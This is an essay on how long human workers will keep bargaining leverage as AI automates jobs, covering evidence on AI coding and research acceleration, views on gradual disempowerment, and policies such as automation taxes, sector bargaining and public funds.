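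About 88 percent of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Because this figure counts changes, it can stay high even if the hours people work fall sharply. Suppose 100 changes used to take a programmer two hours each, and 88 of them now take fifteen minutes while the rest take no human time. Human work has then dropped from 200 hours to 22. AI's share of Google's new code rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 50 percent a year later and then to 75 percent, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, and people reviewed what it wrote. Google's programmers may therefore be writing far less code themselves, but the company still needs them for most changes.

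Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which AI agents significantly increased how much code developers produced, but not how much software the firms released. One likely reason is that people can't review code as fast as AI writes it. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, described in Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026), 45 percent said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

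The people who review code should therefore be in a strong position. But 47 percent of those surveyed said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, and people may still look at the code as well. Even so, many employers are evidently trying to automate review too.

### Months, contracts and decades

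The best AI score on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5 to 41.3 percent. A straight line through those two scores would reach 100 percent in mid-2028, and an S-shaped (logistic) curve would pass 90 percent in about September 2027. Two scores are a weak basis for a forecast, and the remaining projects could be much harder. But the writers' and actors' contracts run until 2030, so AI has more than three years to improve before either union bargains again, about three times as long as the rise to 41.3 percent took.

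Earlier machines took decades to replace people. Ports still need dockworkers about 60 years after containers started to spread, and some airliners still flew with a flight engineer decades after regulators began to approve jets for a crew of two. Ships, cranes and planes are expensive and last a long time, so employers had little reason to scrap them early. But a software company can give all its customers a better AI model on the same day, though the customers may still need years to reorganise their work around it.

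Purely digital work, such as translation or bookkeeping, is likely to have the shortest period of partial automation. Physical work should take longer to automate because each workplace needs its own machines. Robots' software is improving quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on a robotics test, compared with 27.6 to 39.4 percent for the other models with a score. But the test took place in simulation, so it did not account for the need to buy and repair robots.

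A licence can protect a job even after the technology is ready, as the two-pilot rule does, but it may protect fewer people than it seems to. Suppose the law requires a doctor to sign every report on a medical scan, and AI cuts the doctor's time per report from ten minutes to two. One doctor can then sign as many reports as five used to. Unless patients have many more scans, hospitals will need fewer doctors for this work even if the law doesn't change.

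### Which forecast is right?

People who expect AI to need human coworkers only briefly point out that AI is speeding up its own development. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated this at Anthropic for 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. If that happened, few jobs would still need people for long afterwards.

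The estimate is uncertain, however. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole. METR's findings are a good reason to expect rapid progress on tasks with clear answers, but they are much weaker evidence about jobs in which the quality of the work is hard to judge.

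There is also a theoretical reason to expect some human work to last. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI that gets better at each task by learning from data that the work generates. In this model, people's share of all tasks can fall quickly at first but eventually falls more and more slowly. For example, if the share halves each time the number of years doubles, people who do 40 percent of tasks after five years would still do 20 percent after ten and 10 percent after twenty. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but people would do them more cheaply.

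This result assumes that the total amount of capital, including computers, stays fixed, but AI companies are rapidly building more data centres. A long tail of human tasks across the economy doesn't guarantee that any particular job will need people for long, or that pay will keep rising. In the model, wages rise at first and then stagnate when the economy is heading for full automation.

Better benchmark scores alone won't show which forecast is right. Several other observations would be more useful:

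| Observation | Suggests a long window | Suggests a short window |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours per finished project | They level off | They keep falling |
| Code changes at Google DeepMind that need no human | They stay near 12 percent | They rise to a large majority |
| Employers let AI check its own work | Faults increase, and employers bring reviewers back | Faults don't increase |
| Staff are away for several weeks | Output soon stops | Output continues almost as normal |

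Staff absences come closest to measuring bargaining power, because they show how much an employer could produce during a strike. A software team that takes part in 88 percent of changes might still have little leverage if its AI agents could keep customers satisfied for a month without it. Leverage could be high even for a team that works only an hour a day, if the employer could release nothing without that work.

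## Can a temporary advantage secure a lasting share of AI's gains?

Dockworkers and actors each won their terms from employers in a single industry, and most of those terms expire within a few years. AI could affect most industries at once, so displaced workers may find few other jobs, and no union bargains for the whole economy. Whether workers can turn a few years of leverage into a lasting share of the gains depends partly on why they get a share now, and there are four main views about that.

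### Do people have rights because others need their work?

The bleakest view is that employers and governments look after people because they need them to work. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, calls this the "thin veneer" view. On this view, welfare and democracy depend on people's ability to strike, stop buying things or revolt, and would disappear if AI made that ability worthless.

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays, compares AI to oil. Many countries rich in oil or minerals have slow growth and widespread poverty, and one explanation is that a government funded by oil gains little from educating its people. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might have just as little reason to pay for schools or unemployment benefits.

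*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to markets. People influence the economy partly through deliberate acts such as strikes, but mostly because firms need workers and workers spend their wages. If AI did the work, people would have less to spend, and the companies that profited could use their money to weaken the laws that protect everyone else. The paper argues that this could happen without anyone planning it.

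The oil states show that a government's incentives matter but don't determine the outcome. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had slightly more than $8,000 in resource income per person. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 by 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its public fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. According to the essays, few countries could copy Norway, but its experience suggests that institutions are more likely to survive a new source of wealth if they are already strong when it arrives.

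The political power of retired people is also hard to explain on the thin-veneer view, because they have no work to withhold. In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Borretti generally shares the pessimists' fears but acknowledges that baby boomers are the most powerful group in every Western country even though they don't have jobs. They can vote, and most younger people expect to retire one day. Retired coal miners, who relied on a union fund instead of the state, had less protection.

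Leicht's "thick veneer" view is that institutions would work well for some time after full automation and then decay. People support welfare partly because they work too and can imagine losing their own jobs. Wealthy owners of AI might gradually stop seeing why they should pay for people whose lives no longer resemble theirs, and by then people would lack the leverage to restore what they had lost. Leicht rejects both the thin-veneer view and its opposite, "deep utopia", which holds that people want to look after each other and will do so once AI makes it cheap. Low costs wouldn't guarantee that the owners kept paying, since the United States has cut foreign aid even though it was a tiny expense for such a rich country.

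This account is the most plausible of the three, but it is hard to test because it predicts that things will go well at first. It also applies to a later period than the partial automation window. Leicht expects people to keep an advantage at some work for the foreseeable future, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions as an unlikely but very damaging outcome. Even so, if Leicht is right, workers should secure lasting arrangements while employers still need them, because good treatment in the early years would not prove that it will continue.

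### Will the remaining work pay well?

The economist Jones (2026) is much more hopeful in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, arguing that when machines do something very well it becomes cheap, so most spending goes to whatever people still have to do. Farming once employed at least 80 percent of American workers and now employs under 2 percent, yet real income per worker is about 25 times what it was in the late eighteenth century. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, but a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4 because moving, processing and selling the corn still takes so much labour.

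Jones therefore hopes that AI will be far better than people at the jobs it takes. Suppose a product requires two steps, each costing 50 in wages, and AI takes over the first:

| Price of the AI's step | Price of the product | Workers' share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100% |
| 45 | 95 | 53% |
| 1 | 51 | 98% |

The people who did the first step lose their 50 either way, but very cheap AI cuts the price of the product almost in half, provided AI companies compete. If a single company could charge 45 for something that cost it 1, it would keep the difference and customers would save hardly anything.

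Past automation is also less reassuring than Jones suggests. Jones says that labour still gets about two thirds of US national income, but *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes a substantial decline in that share over the past 45 years.

A larger problem is that displaced workers may be unable to get the jobs that remain. Autor and Thompson (2026) note in *Beyond Job Displacement* that automation that raises experts' pay also shuts out less expert workers. A high price for nursing does not help a 55-year-old bookkeeper who cannot afford to train as a nurse. Jones acknowledges this and gives the example of the Captain Swing riots of 1830, when English farm labourers destroyed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. Areas with plenty of other jobs had few riots or none.

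People may also keep well-paid jobs that give them little power. Borretti imagines an economy in which people work as fitness instructors, personal chefs and craft brewers, and points out that nothing would happen if they all went on strike. Services make up about 80 percent of France's economy, but strikes in the other 20 percent can still paralyse the country, so office workers may owe some of their political influence to truck drivers and dockers. Borretti's argument is too pessimistic about some services, since a strike by nurses can do serious harm within hours. Still, counting the jobs that survive automation would not show how much leverage workers have left.

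### Do institutions matter more than technology?

In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue that both pessimists and optimists pay too much attention to technology. Their best example is the late 1990s, when the internet was spreading and productivity was growing quickly, yet ordinary workers' pay rose strongly because unemployment was very low.

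The Economic Policy Institute's *AI—Making Employee Disempowerment New Again* (2026) expresses doubt that rules aimed at a particular technology do much good. In the mid-2010s, many employers used software that rejected applicants who had been out of work for more than six months. A ban would have helped some of those applicants at the expense of other unemployed people, because there were too few jobs for everyone. The paper recommends better social insurance, fewer obstacles to joining a union, and low unemployment.

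In the bargaining model's baseline example, a machine that could earn the employer 30 a week during a dispute reduced the wage from 70 to 55. If low unemployment meant that strikers could earn 50 elsewhere instead of 40, the wage would rise to 60. But if the machine could earn 60, the two sides would together get 110 without an agreement and 100 with one, so the worker would lose the job. Low unemployment would still help the worker find another job, but it would not give them any leverage over the old employer.

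Bivens and Zipperer's historical argument is therefore strongest for technologies that leave plenty of other work. They accept that AI could be an exception but saw no evidence of this in 2024. Their policies would be useful even if it were. The TUC likewise wants the British government to adopt measures that would do good whatever happens with AI.

The TUC wants workers to demand such measures now, while they still have leverage. *Strike while AI is hot*, by the British think tank IPPR, also calls rebuilding worker power an urgent priority. American Compass, a US think tank, agrees that workers need a say but thinks traditional unions "cannot help much", partly because they have nearly disappeared from the private sector. The law affects how hard unions are to form, so their decline is a poor reason to give up on them, though it is a good reason not to rely on existing unions alone.

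### Can AI make workers more valuable?

The fourth view is that governments and companies can choose what kind of AI to develop. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson distinguish five kinds of technology:

| Kind of technology | Example | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers faster at what they already do | An electric cable stripper | Could help or hurt, because prices may fall |
| Improves an existing machine | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Could help or hurt, for the same reason |
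| Automates a task | A robot that installs cables | Makes existing expertise less valuable |
| Lets less expert people do expert work | A blood oximeter | Helps newcomers but may hurt experts |
| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks | Creates demand for new expertise |

They consider only the last kind unambiguously good for workers, and illustrate this with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first would let almost anyone maintain a plane by following instructions, so mechanics' pay would fall. The second would help trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, but it would also let beginners compete with experienced colleagues. The third would teach mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with few experts to displace.

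New tasks have been a major source of work. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new work can be badly paid or short-lived. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and robots now threaten many of them.

Acemoglu and colleagues do not expect the market to produce enough AI that helps workers, because employers may avoid tools that make workers essential and so give workers more bargaining power. Developers build what employers want to buy, and many are also committed to AI that can do everything people can.

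Governments have some influence because they are large customers. Public insurance pays for 43 percent of US health spending, and federal payments and penalties helped electronic records spread from about 10 percent of hospitals to nearly all of them in less than a decade. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest using this purchasing power to support AI that helps nurses and teachers do more. They also want to end the US tax code's preference for investing in software over hiring people, and want people to be paid when AI companies use their work as training data.

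Leicht doubts that governments can steer AI away from full automation if it is much more efficient, because companies and countries that refused it would fall behind. Acemoglu and colleagues reply, in effect, that AI makes too many mistakes to work alone, but a tool that assists an expert can be useful without being perfect. Their argument is less convincing now than it was in February 2026, because AI's success rate on freelance projects has risen rapidly. Their proposals are likely to work best in hospitals and schools, where much of the work is publicly funded and much of it is physical or personal.

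### Why firms may automate too much

Even employers might be better off with less automation. *The AI layoff trap*, an economic model published in March 2026, explains why they could automate too much anyway.

Suppose ten identical firms sell to the same customers. Each firm has 100 tasks, each done by a different worker who earns 100 a week. AI can do a task for 40 a week, so replacing a worker saves the firm 60. The displaced worker finds other income of 50. If workers spend 80 percent of their income on the ten firms' products, the firms together lose 40 a week in sales. The firm that replaced the worker bears a tenth of that loss, so it gains 60 − 4 = 56. The other nine lose 36 between them, so the ten firms as a group gain only 20.

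Firms also have to adapt their work to the AI. Suppose this costs almost nothing for a firm's first task and rises steadily to 100 a week for its last. A firm then automates until the next task would cost 56 to adapt, although the ten firms would together earn most by stopping at 20:

| | Tasks automated at each firm | Change in each firm's weekly profit |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0 | 0 |
| Best for the ten firms together | 20 | +200 |
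| What each firm chooses | 56 | −448 |

Each firm chooses 56 whatever the others do. A firm that held back would forgo the savings and still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs.

Workers at one firm can reduce excess automation but have no reason to eliminate it. If they win severance worth 20 a week for each automated task, their firm saves less by replacing them. If workers at all ten firms win the same terms, each firm automates about 38 tasks, still far more than 20. Most of the lost sales fall on the other nine firms, whose owners are not in the negotiations. The ten firms could promise each other to automate less, but each would gain by breaking the promise, and outsiders would struggle to see how much a firm had automated.

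The preferred remedy in the model is a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that automating it causes other firms. In the example, a tax of 36 reduces a firm's gain per task from 56 to 20, so the firm stops automating after 20 tasks. The government could spend the revenue on retraining. If displaced workers then earned 75 instead of 50, each layoff would cost the firms only 20 in sales, and the tax could fall to 18.

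Other policies would share the gains but do little to slow automation. A tax on profits takes the same percentage whatever a firm does, so the most profitable number of tasks to automate stays the same. A universal basic income supports people's spending, but an individual firm still gains 56 from its first layoff. Even giving workers half of all profits would reduce automation only from 56 tasks to about 54.

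These results depend on strong assumptions. The basic model covers one industry and one period, with identical firms and no foreign competitors, and the firms' owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. It also measures money rather than goods, so it can omit what customers gain when AI makes things cheaper. The most important assumption is that displaced workers end up with less income than before. If they quickly found equally good jobs, there would be no excess automation, and if they found better ones, firms would automate too little.

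The incentive in the model is therefore plausible, but the model doesn't show that its effect is large, and the effect may so far be too small to detect. The model also complicates Bivens and Zipperer's advice. If governments keep unemployment low, displaced workers recover more of their income and the problem shrinks, but extra public spending that doesn't help them find good jobs would leave the problem unchanged.

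### Which gains would last?

Within one firm, money that workers already hold is safer than a promise. Across the economy, few measures are as safe as money in the bank, because a later government can repeal almost any law. They still differ in how often workers would need to use their power:

| Measure | When workers need power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sector-wide bargaining | At every renewal | Employers may no longer fear a strike |
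| Tax on automation | To pass it, and then to defend it | A later government can repeal it |
| Public fund | Mostly while building it up | A later government can cut the payments |
| Worker-owned fund | Mostly once, to acquire the assets | It depends on courts protecting small owners |
| Portable benefits | To set them up, and then to keep them funded | A levy on pay shrinks when pay does |
| Right to consultation | Once to pass it, but continually to get results | Employers can listen and then go ahead |

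Sector-wide bargaining could address the layoff trap better than bargaining at one firm. If a binding contract required all ten firms to pay severance of about 39 a week for each automated task, each firm would automate about 20 tasks. The contract would have to cover nearly every firm, because any firm outside it would still gain by automating more. The TUC notes that Nordic countries, where unions bargain for whole sectors, are among the heaviest users of AI, so such bargaining evidently doesn't prevent firms from adopting AI. But these contracts still have to be renewed, and workers whom employers no longer need would have little to bargain with.

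A tax on automation can outlast workers' ability to strike, because voters can defend it. It could also bring in more money as automation spreads, unlike taxes on wages. But companies that could move the work abroad would have a strong argument for repeal, so several countries might have to introduce the tax together.

Funds are the best way to turn a temporary advantage into lasting income, because their assets can keep earning after workers lose their leverage. They need enough money early, before AI companies' shares become too expensive, and a small fund would pay each person very little. Ownership is also not completely secure. In response to a proposal to give everyone a share of the world's computing power, Leicht asks why the powerful couldn't take it back. A fund that pays every voter directly would at least give most people a reason to defend it.

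IPPR's portable benefits would follow workers from job to job. A levy would finance a shared fund, and each worker could spend their share on training, legal help or union membership. Paying for union membership is the most unusual feature, because it could help workers renew their bargaining power instead of using it once. But if the levy were a percentage of pay, it would bring in less as AI replaced workers, just as a fall in paid work reduces contributions to Hollywood's health funds.

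IPPR also wants laws that require employers to disclose their use of AI and consult staff about it, and that put workers on company boards. Such rights cover workers without a union, but they do little for those who are displaced. A board seat is worth much more if workers have enough votes to block a decision.

### Do strong groups share what they win?

Workers who are still hard to replace could use their leverage to win laws or funds for everyone, but the groups in the earlier sections mostly protected themselves. The longshoremen's fund paid full members and gave nothing to the casual workers who did much of the heavy labor. The coal miners' union repeatedly raised wages but left the royalty for pensions unchanged. Professional groups behave similarly. Acemoglu and colleagues want looser licensing rules so that nurses can use AI to do some of doctors' work, and they expect doctors to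 resist.

Groups are more likely to share when they need each other. The Los Angeles watchmen had so much leverage because thousands of longshoremen were expected to respect their picket line. Eastern's flight engineers lost their strike because pilots were willing to replace them, so an alliance with the pilots would have helped them a great deal. Workers therefore have a selfish reason to share with anyone who could replace them, but this reason disappears when the replacement is a machine.

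Fear of AI may also persuade well-paid workers that they need allies. In Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026), Tim Newman of the advocacy group TechEquity says high wages and perks gave technology workers an "illusion of protection" that kept them away from unions. A software engineer describes a surge of organising among colleagues who have realised even good performers can lose their jobs overnight. If these workers organise while their employers still need them, they could demand terms that also cover junior staff and contractors, though they may not.

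Displaced workers can't count on such generosity, so they have more to gain from taxes and public funds that cover everyone than from another group's contract. Even a successful revolt may mainly benefit other people. The Captain Swing riots added to the pressure for the Great Reform Act of 1832, which gave political power to England's middle class rather than to the farm labourers who had lost their winter work.
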